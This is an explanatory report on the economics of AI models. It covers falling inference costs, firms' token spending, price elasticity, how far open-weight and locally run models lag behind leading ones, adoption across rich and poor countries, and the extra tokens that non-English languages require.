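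Jean-Stanislas Denain replied about four months later in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Denain accepted that reinforcement learning improves performance largely through longer outputs and that a new capability can be expensive at first, but disputed that it stays expensive. Developers can distil the leading model into a smaller one and train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.

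In the main example, FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 at its low reasoning setting used about 5 million for the same score. That is 8.6 times fewer tokens, but the cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token cost roughly three times as much. The task became cheaper even though each token became more expensive, the reverse of the example at the start of this section.

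A threefold fall in eight months is about 5-fold a year (3^(12/8) ≈ 5.2), at the low end of the 5-fold to 10-fold range that Denain considered typical. If building a complex piece of software costs 50,000 dollars with the first model able to do it, the same work two years later would cost 500 dollars at the 10-fold rate and 2,000 dollars at the 5-fold rate.

Denain added that the fall might slow down. Models below some size may never make good general agents, however well developers train them. Distilled models seem more brittle, and they tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks, which would make the measured fall faster than the real one. Denain also pointed out that Ord had read the 10,000-fold figure from a few points on charts whose horizontal axes had no numbers, and that better training methods had probably appeared since.

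The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Denain's evidence that a fixed task gets cheaper is convincing, since it agrees with nearly every other estimate of falling prices. Ord is concerned with the newest capabilities. If each one is expensive to use when it arrives, a customer who always wants the newest will always pay a high price, even though last year's version has become cheap. The customer can stop paying that price once an existing model is good enough. A firm that sorts invoices may already have such a model, but a firm whose rivals are using the best model to find flaws in its software may have to keep upgrading.

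### AI cost compared with human cost

Even when a model's cost per task is high, it may be less than a person would charge. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A 2026 analysis of METR's data found that, on tasks near this length, using the models cost about 3% of what people would have charged.

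The percentage did not rise from one leading model to the next, although the tasks had grown from minutes to hours. The length of task that models could complete doubled about every three months with no limit on spending, and still doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months when the analysis counted only successes that cost less than one thirty-second of the human price. By this measure, the rising cost of using leading models reflects longer tasks rather than a higher price for the same amount of work.

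Ord had come to a less favourable conclusion in December 2025 from a METR chart that showed how far each model got with a given budget. He calculated that GPT-5 cost about 13 dollars an hour on 45-minute tasks but 120 dollars an hour on two-hour tasks, as much as a human engineer. According to the later analysis, this method divides the budget needed for the hardest successes by the length of a typical task. GPT-5's median cost for a successful task of one to two hours was only 1.29 dollars. The chart's cost estimates for o3 and GPT-5 were also based on o1's much higher prices, a weakness that Ord had pointed out. The later figures are therefore probably closer to what a typical success costs, but they also depend on several assumptions.

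The 3% figure covers only successful attempts. If failures cost as much as successes, a success rate of 50% doubles the expected cost of one completed task (the cost of pass) to 6%. In the analysis, including failures made little difference for most models but raised the cost of o1 and o3, which incurred high costs on tasks they never finished.

A larger omission is the cost of finding out which attempts failed. METR's tests score the work automatically, but most employers would need a person to check it. Suppose checking takes a tenth of the time that the task itself would take, and a person redoes the half that the model got wrong:

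total cost = 3% (model) + 10% (checking) + 50% (redoing failures) = 63% of the human cost

For work of this kind, reliability matters far more than the price of tokens. The total would still be 60% if the model were free, but would fall to 23% if the model succeeded nine times in ten at its current price.

The cost estimates are also rough. METR's data gave only the total number of tokens for each attempt, so the analysis multiplied that total by the simple average of the input and output prices. This probably makes the models look too expensive, because most of the tokens agents use are input, and much of that input is cached and cheap. Two other problems would make the models look too cheap. The successes may have come disproportionately from tasks that happened to be cheap, and the human times for many of the longest tasks are estimates that nobody has checked by having a person do the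 work.

Even with these caveats, running the models probably costs much less than paying people to do these tasks. If the true figure were five times the 3% estimate, the tokens would still cost only 15% of what a person would. But the estimate covers well-defined software tasks with a clear test of success, and it leaves out the human work that surrounds such tasks in most jobs.

### What American firms pay

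Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment to American businesses, can see what its customers actually paid for tokens. Unlike posted prices and test runs, those payments reflect which models firms choose and how much of their input is cached. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, customers paid 1.15 dollars per million tokens at the peak in March 2026 and 0.68 dollars in September, a fall of 41%.

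Caching makes amounts this low possible even with expensive models. The 50-round agent described above costs about 1.08 dollars per million tokens, although the posted price of fresh input is 8 dollars. Ramp's spring figures for individual models ranged from 7 cents per million tokens for GPT-5 nano to 1.42 dollars for GPT-5.5.

The average fell 41% because OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices during the summer and some customers moved to cheaper models. The most capable models' share of tokens dropped from 53% in August to 45% in September, and Ramp heard from firms that now give employees a mid-priced model by default. If the most capable models cost $1.50 and the others $0.40, this shift alone would cut the average price by 9%.

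Cheaper suppliers had little to do with the fall in average price. Only 6.4% of the businesses that paid for AI used the routing services through which Ramp tracks open-weight models. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that since the start of August the average price had fallen 38% for OpenAI's models, to 48 cents, and 22% for Anthropic's, to 90 cents.

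Bills fell more slowly, and may not have fallen at all. Among the 1% of firms that spend the most on AI, median spending per employee fell 9.7%, from 7,976 dollars in July to 7,205 in August. Many engineers take holidays in August, and Ramp warns that figures for such a small group are volatile. Ramp first put July's figure at about 7,400 dollars, then raised it when late transactions arrived. A similar revision to August's figure would reduce the drop to under 3%.

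Most firms spend too little on AI to save much. TechInformed reports that in Ramp's summer survey, the median firm that paid for AI spent $12 per employee a month, while the median among the top 1% was about 620 times as much.

### Do lower prices raise total spending?

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found many new uses for cheaper steam power. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, and many people in the AI industry expect it to apply to tokens. Fortune (2026) quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who sees the paradox in spending on language models, which had doubled since late 2025 even though the price of a token had fallen more than 90% since 2023.

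Whether a lower price raises total spending depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is the same at every price:

change in spending = (change in price)^(1 + elasticity)

With an elasticity of −1, halving the price doubles the quantity and leaves spending unchanged. With −2, the quantity quadruples and spending doubles. With −0.5, the quantity rises by about 41% and spending falls by about 29%.

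Slok's comparison can't establish the elasticity, because the models also became much more capable and many more firms began to use agents while prices were changing. Spending might have risen just as much if prices had stayed the same.

Demirer and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of price by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model on OpenRouter, so that differences in model quality could not explain differences in sales. They estimated a price elasticity of −1.11 from 32,539 daily observations, which implies that halving the price would raise a host's revenue by about 8%.

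The effect must be smaller for the whole market, because when one host cuts its price, many of its new customers come from other hosts and their tokens don't add to the total. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so part of the measured response doesn't come from customers. Demirer and colleagues concluded that lower prices do not raise total spending in the short run. A separate estimate, which grouped similar models together and used 27 weeks of OpenRouter data, put the elasticity at about −0.78. At that value, halving the price would reduce spending by about 14%.

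A large discount in the summer of 2026 shows how easily users switching from other models can be mistaken for new demand. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes the effects of the discount, which made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra 60% cheaper and GPT-5.6 Luna 90% cheaper on the platform for about two weeks.

| Model | Price compared with before | Daily tokens compared with before | Implied spending compared with before |
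|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 0.4 | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| Luna | 0.1 | 13.8 | 1.4 |
| Sol (no discount) | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Customers spent more on both discounted models, as the paradox would predict. But the two models' combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose by 7.1 percentage points, and about three quarters of that gain came from OpenAI's competitors and most of the rest from other OpenAI models. Both models were less than three weeks old when the discounts began, so their use would probably have grown anyway.

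The long-run response could be much stronger. Firms need time to find uses for cheap tokens, build software around them and trust the results, so a study of daily prices can't detect the full effect. Demirer and colleagues note that the enormous growth in token use is consistent with such a delay. Better models attracting customers could also explain the growth, and no one has yet separated the two explanations.

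Some sellers would prefer to stop charging by the token. Roytburg reports that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wants large customers to pay only for completed work. The seller would then pay for failed attempts and overly long reasoning, and customers could compare prices per task directly.

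## How long does a leading capability take to reach a small budget?

Anyone with a few cents can usually ask a leading model a question on the day it goes on sale, but heavy use of the same capability takes longer to fit a small budget. The price of matching GPT-4's scores on four common tests took one to two years to fall to 50 cents per million tokens. The best models that fit on a single gaming graphics card have trailed the leading models by about 6 to 12 months.

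### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of how capabilities spread as training gets cheaper. A developer's money buys a number of operations, which depends on the hardware. Those operations produce a model of a certain quality, which depends on the algorithms:

performance = algorithms(hardware(dollars spent on training))

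As hardware and algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less to reach, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For example, training a program to label the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image test, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The same improvements let a given sum of money buy higher performance, which is called the performance effect.

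Pilz and colleagues imagine three actors: a large investor trying to build the best model in the world, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual or academic with very little money. A useful capability appears once a model's performance passes a threshold. At first nobody can afford to train such a model. As training becomes more efficient, the large investor can afford it first, then the company, and eventually the individual. But the same gains let the large investor train better models, so by the time the individual gets the capability, the investor has models that do much more. The largest investor therefore tends to discover each new capability first, and keeps a lead even as older capabilities spread.

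If costs fall at a steady rate, the wait depends on the ratio between the two budgets:

years of waiting = log(large budget / small budget) / log(yearly factor)

Epoch AI estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. Suppose the first model with some capability costs 1 billion dollars to train, and the price of computing stays the same. A company with 10 million dollars could train an equally good model after about 2.6 years, and a laboratory with 100,000 dollars could do so after about 5.1 years. By the time the company can train its model, a leader still spending 1 billion dollars could train one that would have cost 100 billion at the start.

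The wait grows if the leader keeps raising its budget. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020 and GPT-4 up to $100 million by 2023. If the leader's spending grows 2.4-fold a year, as the cost of the largest training runs has since 2016, someone with a fixed budget waits about six months longer for each year's new capabilities than for the previous year's. Leading developers also share less than they used to. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and training data in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4.

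Latecomers can catch up where better performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget gains almost nothing. Something similar happened on MMLU, where by February 2025 an 18-cent model had caught up with the leaders of mid-2024. But in direct contests such as share trading or lawsuits, having even a slightly better model than the opponent can be worth a great deal.

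Pilz and colleagues' model describes the cost of training an AI model, while the price charts track the cost of using one that someone else has trained. They acknowledge that most people gain access through an API or by downloading an open-weight model. Thousands of API customers in effect share the cost of one training run, so none has to wait until they can afford their own.

The same formula roughly estimates the wait for heavy users. If the price of a fixed score falls 13-fold a year, a customer with a hundredth of another's budget can do the same amount of work about 1.8 years later. If it falls 5-fold, the wait is 2.9 years. Gundlach and colleagues argue that much of the progress on advanced tests has required more expensive models, so large spenders keep a lead here too.

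### What a hundred dollars buys

In November 2022, $100 bought 5 million tokens from GPT-3.5, enough for about 12,500 pages of an ordinary book. In October 2024, the same number of tokens cost 35 cents from Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, which scored ten points higher on MMLU. At that price, $100 bought about 1.4 billion tokens, or roughly 3.6 million pages.

A customer could instead buy the same number of tokens from a better model. In November 2022, the best MMLU score available for 20 dollars per million tokens was GPT-3.5's 64.8. By October 2024, Epoch AI's table included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 88 and cost 6 dollars per million tokens. Five million tokens therefore cost 30 dollars, compared with 100 dollars for GPT-3.5 in 2022.

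GPT-4's level of capability became affordable almost as quickly, at least on one test. GPT-4, which scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, cost $37.50 per million tokens on 14 March 2023. Claude 3 Haiku matched that score on 4 March 2024 at 50 cents per million tokens. A budget of $100 bought 2.7 million tokens at GPT-4's price and 200 million at Claude 3 Haiku's.

The wait was longer on some other tests. The next table shows when GPT-4's score first became available for 50 cents or less. It uses Epoch AI's figures, except for the corrected date of Gemini 1.5 Flash's price cut.

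| Test | First model to match GPT-4 for 50 cents or less | Date | Months after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 12 |
| HumanEval | Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 12 |
| Chatbot Arena | Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 15 |
| MMLU | Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | 23 |

The 12-month figure for GPQA Diamond is the least reliable of the four, because Haiku only just reached GPT-4's low score. On MMLU, which covers far more subjects, the wait was almost twice as long.

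How long a customer has to wait also depends on how much work they have. At GPT-4's launch price, a question and answer totalling 1,000 tokens cost less than 4 cents, so hardly anyone would have needed to wait for a lower price. A researcher with a million documents of 200 tokens each would have paid 7,500 dollars at that price. A year later the job cost 100 dollars with Haiku, if Haiku was good enough for it.

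### Running a model on a gaming card

People can also run an open-weight model on their own hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that could run on a single top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The card then cost a little under $2,500, not counting the rest of the computer. The memory shortage of 2026 has probably raised that price.

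Epoch AI first worked out how large a model the card could hold. At about 4 bits per parameter, each billion parameters takes roughly 0.54 gigabytes. The model's working record of the conversation takes about 6.6 gigabytes for 8,000 tokens, and other software takes about 2 more. That leaves room for about 40 billion parameters on the 32-gigabyte RTX 5090 and about 27 billion on the earlier 24-gigabyte RTX 4090.

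The researchers then fitted one trend line to the best open-weight models within these limits and another to the leading models of any size. The two lines were an average of 6.3 months apart on Artificial Analysis's general index, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 7.4 on GPQA Diamond and 12.4 on Chatbot Arena.

The Arena figure may be the closest to ordinary use, because voters write their own questions. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open-weight models for particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer than most of these figures. Phi 4, for example, scores well on tests but recalls rare facts poorly. On the Arena, though, the small models were catching up, gaining about 125 points a year while the leading models gained 80.

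Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) described open models that run on a personal computer as "accessible for billions of people". That may be true of the smallest models, but far fewer people can spend 2,500 dollars on a graphics card to run the larger ones.

Buying a graphics card is rarely the cheapest option for one person. At Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B's output price of 15 cents per million tokens, 2,500 dollars would pay for about 17 billion tokens. A card generating 100 tokens a second for a single user would have to run nonstop for more than five years to produce as much. The main reasons to own the hardware are that the data never leave the building and no company can change or withdraw the model.

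### How far open-weight models trail

Larger open-weight models, which need more than one gaming card, are closer to the leading models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap on an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. For each major release, Raschka counted the days from when a closed model on public sale first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public.

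By this method, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had been 71 days behind at its release, and DeepSeek-R1 had been 130 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the leading open-weight model but was 93 days behind. If a new open-weight leader came out every 90 days, each 64 days behind at release, the lag would climb from 64 days to 154 before dropping back to 64, and would average about 109 days.

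Most other estimates are a little longer. Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight model lagged behind the leading closed model on each day from January to May 2026, using its capabilities index, which combines many tests. It counted the lag from the last date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better than that open-weight model, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model has to have the higher estimated score. An earlier Epoch AI study found an average of about three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

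Several other groups have measured the lag on particular kinds of work. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* both cover computer security. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports results from a test of how well models understand photographs of partly assembled furniture.

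| Estimate | What it compares | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, best open-weight model | December 2026 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General index, daily average | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter test |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 |
| AISI | Short security tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 5 |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks on a network | July 2026 | Almost 7 |
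| Barry | Security index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 |

The lag seems to be longer on specialised or lengthy work than on general tests. This may be partly because developers of open-weight models train them more heavily for public tests. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse than closed ones on tests with private questions, so figures from general tests probably understate the lag.

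It is hard to tell whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four, while AISI found that the lag on security work had narrowed after being 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Individual releases also change the gap considerably. According to SemiAnalysis, Mixtral 8x7B brought open models closer to GPT-4 in December 2023, but GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o then pulled ahead. DeepSeek-V3 almost matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

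An open-weight model can still be expensive to run at home. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Even at 4 bits per parameter, its weights would fill 48 RTX 5090 cards, which would cost $120,000 at $2,500 each.

Most people with small budgets therefore benefit from large open-weight models by paying a company to host them. The saving varies widely. On security tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released four months later. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later. These estimates use the developers' posted prices, and other hosts may charge more or less.

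### What shortens the lag

Developers with much less computing power can catch up partly by distilling the leading models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation can cut the computation needed to match a model several-fold, even across a broad range of tests. Distillation also takes little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's ability to smaller models, and the Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

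Small student models still score well below their teacher. On GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%, its 32-billion-parameter student 62.1% and its 1.5-billion-parameter student 33.8%. The smaller student, which can run on a phone, scored about the same as GPT-4 did in 2023. But it matches GPT-4 only on this test, and Epoch AI doubts that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

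Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, argues that distillation contributed at most a little to Moonshot's Kimi K3, and credits the company's own work on data, algorithms and training.

Published methods help too, and sometimes just knowing that something is possible is enough for a developer. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information was public. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek has published many of its techniques, including those that let it train DeepSeek-V3 with about a tenth of the computation Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model.

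Published techniques also help the leaders, who can apply them with far more computing power. Epoch AI therefore concludes that distillation narrows the gap more than copying published techniques does, but probably not enough to make up for a tenfold difference in computation.

### What could lengthen it

The difference in computing power is already about that large. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the developer of the GLM models, combined. American export controls add to the difference. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of chip-making equipment and the most powerful AI chips (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*). Because Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, a shortage of chips in China could delay those models for users everywhere.

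In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap between American and Chinese models was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. It was less sure about the longer term, because Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad or smuggle chips, and China may eventually make enough good chips itself.

Leading developers could also keep their best models private or sell them only to chosen customers. Nobody else could then use those models through an API, so rivals could not distil them. The published lags would also be too short, because they start from the day a closed model goes on public sale. If a company used a model internally for six months before releasing it, an open-weight model that appeared to be three months behind would be nine months behind.

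The supply of open weights depends on a few companies that often change their minds. Meta's chief executive argued for open models in 2024, but by April 2026 the company reportedly planned to keep its next generation closed, at least at first. Alibaba showed signs of doing the same. Mozilla reports that during the summer a large American developer returned to releasing weights, and that officials in Washington considered banning open weights but decided against it.

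Closed models may also gain a lasting advantage from their users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could train their models continuously on feedback from live use. A developer that only releases weights would find this much harder because it sees little of how people use its model.

Long reasoning makes it harder to run good models at home. The record of the conversation held in memory grows with every token, and Epoch AI estimates that it takes up about 15 gigabytes when a reasoning model writes 20,000 tokens. On an RTX 5090, that would leave room for a model with about 25 billion parameters instead of 40 billion. At the same rate, an agent with a history of 100,000 tokens would need about 75 gigabytes for the record alone, more than twice the card's memory. Newer designs can store the record more compactly. A computer can also move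 part of the model to its ordinary memory, but the model then runs much more slowly.

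## What does cheaper AI change for people and institutions with little money?

Most individuals don't pay for tokens, because they use a chatbot that is free or costs a flat monthly fee, and the company that runs it pays for the computing. OpenAI set the price of ChatGPT Plus at 20 dollars a month in 2023. A year at that price would take more than a fifth of the average income in a low-income country, which is at most about 1,100 dollars a year, so most people there can realistically use only the free version.

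API prices affect these users indirectly, by influencing how good a model a company can afford to give away. Someone who asks 20 questions a day, with each question and answer totaling 1,000 tokens, uses 7.3 million tokens a year. Those tokens would have cost $146 at GPT-3.5's price in late 2022 and about 50 cents at Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B's price two years later. Users of the free version of ChatGPT got a better model when OpenAI added GPT-4o mini to it.

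Organisations that build services on these models, such as a tutoring charity or a farm advice line, pay by the token. Making the payment can be harder for them than affording it. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) notes that firms in developing countries may struggle to get foreign currency, or to use a credit card, to buy tokens from foreign providers. The most advanced firms can often work around this, but smaller ones cannot.

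### AI use by country income

By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, according to the World Bank. The figure was 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. About 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with roughly a quarter in low-income countries, so ChatGPT users made up about 23% of the whole population in the richest group and under 0.2% in the poorest, a gap of more than 100-fold.

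The World Bank data page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that in May 2025, internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income countries and 8 times as often as those in lower-middle-income countries.

Microsoft publishes a broader measure, an estimate of the share of each country's working-age population that uses any generative AI product. *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the estimates are based on anonymous data from Microsoft's own software, adjusted for differences in device access. Estimates for countries where most people have only a phone probably depend more on these adjustments.

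The table's earlier figures come from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) and *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026). Those for the latest quarter come from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The Global North and South are broadly the richer and poorer countries.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
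| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in use between the North and the South widened in percentage points, as Microsoft reports, but the ratio hardly changed, because use grew by 26% in the North and 24% in the South. Over the same period, the price of a given level of performance was falling roughly 13-fold a year. If that price had been the main barrier for poorer users, use should have grown faster in the South than in the North. This is weak evidence, though, because free chatbots were available throughout.

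Misra and colleagues also found considerable use among people in poorer countries who are online. This seems to conflict with the World Bank's 50-fold difference, but Microsoft's share counts occasional and daily users equally, while the World Bank's figure counts visits. The Global South also includes large middle-income countries, so its combined figures obscure how little the poorest countries use AI.

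Middle-income countries, where about three quarters of the world's people live, took up ChatGPT quickly at first. When it launched in November 2022, more than 70% of its traffic came from the United States, but within six months middle-income countries accounted for half. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) puts their share at more than 40% in mid-2025, so the early surge does not seem to have continued.

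### Farms, clinics and schools

The clearest cost figures are for advice to farmers. Governments have traditionally sent agents to visit villages, but one agent in Nigeria may serve 5,000 to 10,000 farmers. According to the World Bank, in-person advice costs 30 to 35 dollars per farmer a year, videos shown to groups cost about 3.50 dollars, and automated phone services cost as little as 15 cents.

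The 15-cent figure comes from Ama Krushi, a phone service in the Indian state of Odisha that now reaches more than 7 million farmers. A randomised evaluation in 2025 found that it improved farming practices, increased harvests and reduced severe crop losses. The benefits were 9 to 15 times the cost. At 15 cents per farmer, that implies a gain of only $1.35 to $2.25 a year, so the ratio is high mainly because the service is so cheap.

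Most of this fall in cost came from phones and recordings rather than language models. With a language model, a farmer can also describe a particular field, send a picture of a diseased leaf and ask follow-up questions. The World Bank cites an early estimate that such services could cost a tenth as much as earlier digital ones, but it comes from a web page by OpenAI, which sells the models. The World Bank also gives an implied cost of less than 1 dollar per conversation, which could still be far more than 15 cents a year.

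Tokens would be a small part of the cost of an AI phone service that advises farmers. Suppose a farmer asks 50 questions a year, and each one takes 3,000 input tokens, including reference material, and 500 output tokens. With GPT-4o mini, the tokens would cost less than 4 cents a year. Phone calls, speech recognition, local crop data and staff to check the advice would probably cost more.

The evidence that AI advice raises harvests is weaker than the evidence on cost. Users of Virtual Agronomist, a service in seven African countries, had yields 1.4 to 1.9 times those of neighbours who did not use it. But farmers chose whether to join, so those who did may have been more skilled or better able to afford fertiliser.

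In clinics, language models have so far improved health workers' practices more than patients' health. The World Bank describes a trial in Kenya in which health workers who received alerts and feedback from a model kept better records and followed guidelines more closely, for example on drug doses. Patients' outcomes did not improve significantly. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) tested a similar tool, AI Consult, which runs in the background and checks for possible errors at key points in a visit, such as diagnosis. The study found no significant difference in patient-reported outcomes.

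Other trials had more basic problems. In Nigeria, a model did not reliably identify missed diagnoses. Health workers considered its feedback helpful but were poor at telling good advice from bad. In Rwanda, researchers wanted a model to decide on referrals using audio recordings of consultations, but nearly a quarter of the recordings were inaudible or incomplete.

Few studies can settle whether such tools help. A review cited by the World Bank found 9,762 studies of AI in health, but only 57 tested a tool for frontline care with real patients and staff in a low-resource setting. Of those, 17 measured the tool's effect on health, quality of care or efficiency. The better-tested uses mostly involve image recognition, and falling token prices do little to reduce its cost. In Bangladesh, for instance, AI screening for diabetic eye disease let clinics examine 39.5% more patients a day.

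The results for tutoring are more encouraging. The World Bank reports on a synthesis of six randomised studies in five countries, in which about 30 sessions of AI tutoring raised learning by an average of 0.12 standard deviations. It equates this to at least 0.56 years of schooling, because students in low- and middle-income countries typically take 4.7 years to gain one standard deviation:

0.12 × 4.7 ≈ 0.56

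However, 10 of the 17 estimates behind the average come from American programmes that predate ChatGPT, and six of those 10 come from a programme that alternated software with human tutors. Studies in poorer countries found larger gains. An AI tutor in Ghana raised mathematics scores by 0.36 standard deviations, and a chatbot in Nigeria raised scores on two measures by 0.21 and 0.31. With so few trials, these gains may not hold elsewhere.

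A chatbot's design also affects how well students learn. In a trial in Türkiye, students with an ordinary chatbot did better while they had it, but once they lost access they did worse than students who had never used one. A version with safeguards against copying answers mostly avoided this harm.

A trial with small-business owners in Kenya suggests that cheap AI advice can widen the gap between stronger and weaker businesses. An assistant built on GPT-4 raised the performance of businesses that were already doing well and lowered that of the weaker ones. The World Bank attributes the difference to management practices that the weaker firms lacked.

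### The token penalty

The same money buys fewer words of AI processing in most languages than in English, because models charge by the token. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary built from sample text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while words in other languages are split into several. A letter from a rare script may take up to three tokens, because the computer stores it as three bytes and the vocabulary has no entry for it.

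Researchers measure the penalty by counting tokens in the same text in two languages:

token penalty = tokens in the language ÷ tokens in English

A penalty of 2 doubles the price of processing a text and halves how much of it a model can take in at once. It also slows the answer, because the model writes one token at a time.

*Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) counts the tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. Câmara founded a company that develops language models, but anyone can repeat the count with public tokenizers. The next table compares OpenAI's 2023 tokenizer, used by GPT-3.5 Turbo, with its 2024 successor, used by GPT-4o mini. The prices are for text that would take a million tokens in English, at the blended prices of 2 dollars per million tokens for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 26 cents for GPT-4o mini.

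| Language | Penalty, 2023 | Penalty, 2024 | Price with GPT-3.5 Turbo (dollars) | Price with GPT-4o mini (dollars) | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.26 | 8-fold |
| Hindi | 5.41 | 1.53 | 10.82 | 0.40 | 27-fold |
| Bengali | 6.11 | 1.69 | 12.22 | 0.44 | 28-fold |
| Tamil | 9.55 | 2.31 | 19.10 | 0.61 | 31-fold |
| Swahili | 1.98 | 1.42 | 3.96 | 0.37 | 11-fold |
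| Yorùbá | 4.63 | 3.14 | 9.26 | 0.82 | 11-fold |
| Amharic | 9.99 | 6.76 | 19.98 | 1.77 | 11-fold |

For Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, the price of the same text fell more than three times as much as it did for English. Price charts based on English text therefore understate the fall for hundreds of millions of people. The price fell much less for Amharic, the most widely used working language of Ethiopia's government. Amharic speakers paid nearly as much in July 2024 as English speakers had paid in March 2023.

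Amharic needs 6.76 times as many tokens as English for the same text, and Hindi needs 1.53 times as many. If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, Amharic reaches a given price about nine months after English, and Hindi about two months after. Apart from price, the extra tokens reduce how much text a model can take in at once. A 128,000-token limit allows the equivalent of about 84,000 English tokens in Hindi, but only about 19,000 in Amharic.

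Newer tokenizers have reduced the penalty by very different amounts. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) tested the tokenizers of widely used 2026 models, six of them on 124 translations of the same news articles. The median penalty ranged from 1.69 to 2.15 across tokenizers. For Hindi it ranged from 1.34 with Google's Gemma 3 to 4.56 with Alibaba's Qwen3, and for Khmer from 2.43 with Gemma 3 to 14.32 with a tokenizer from the French company Mistral. At the same price per token, a Khmer text would cost nearly six times as much with the Mistral tokenizer as with Gemma 3's. If prices fell 13-fold a year, they would take about eight months to offset that difference.

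The penalty can also offset the savings from running an open-weight model offline. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found that Bengali needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o but about 4.5 times as many with the open-weight models Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The paper describes this as a trade-off for learners who want to avoid API charges. The trade-off doesn't apply to every open-weight model, since Gemma 3 splits Hindi into fewer tokens than OpenAI's tokenizer does.

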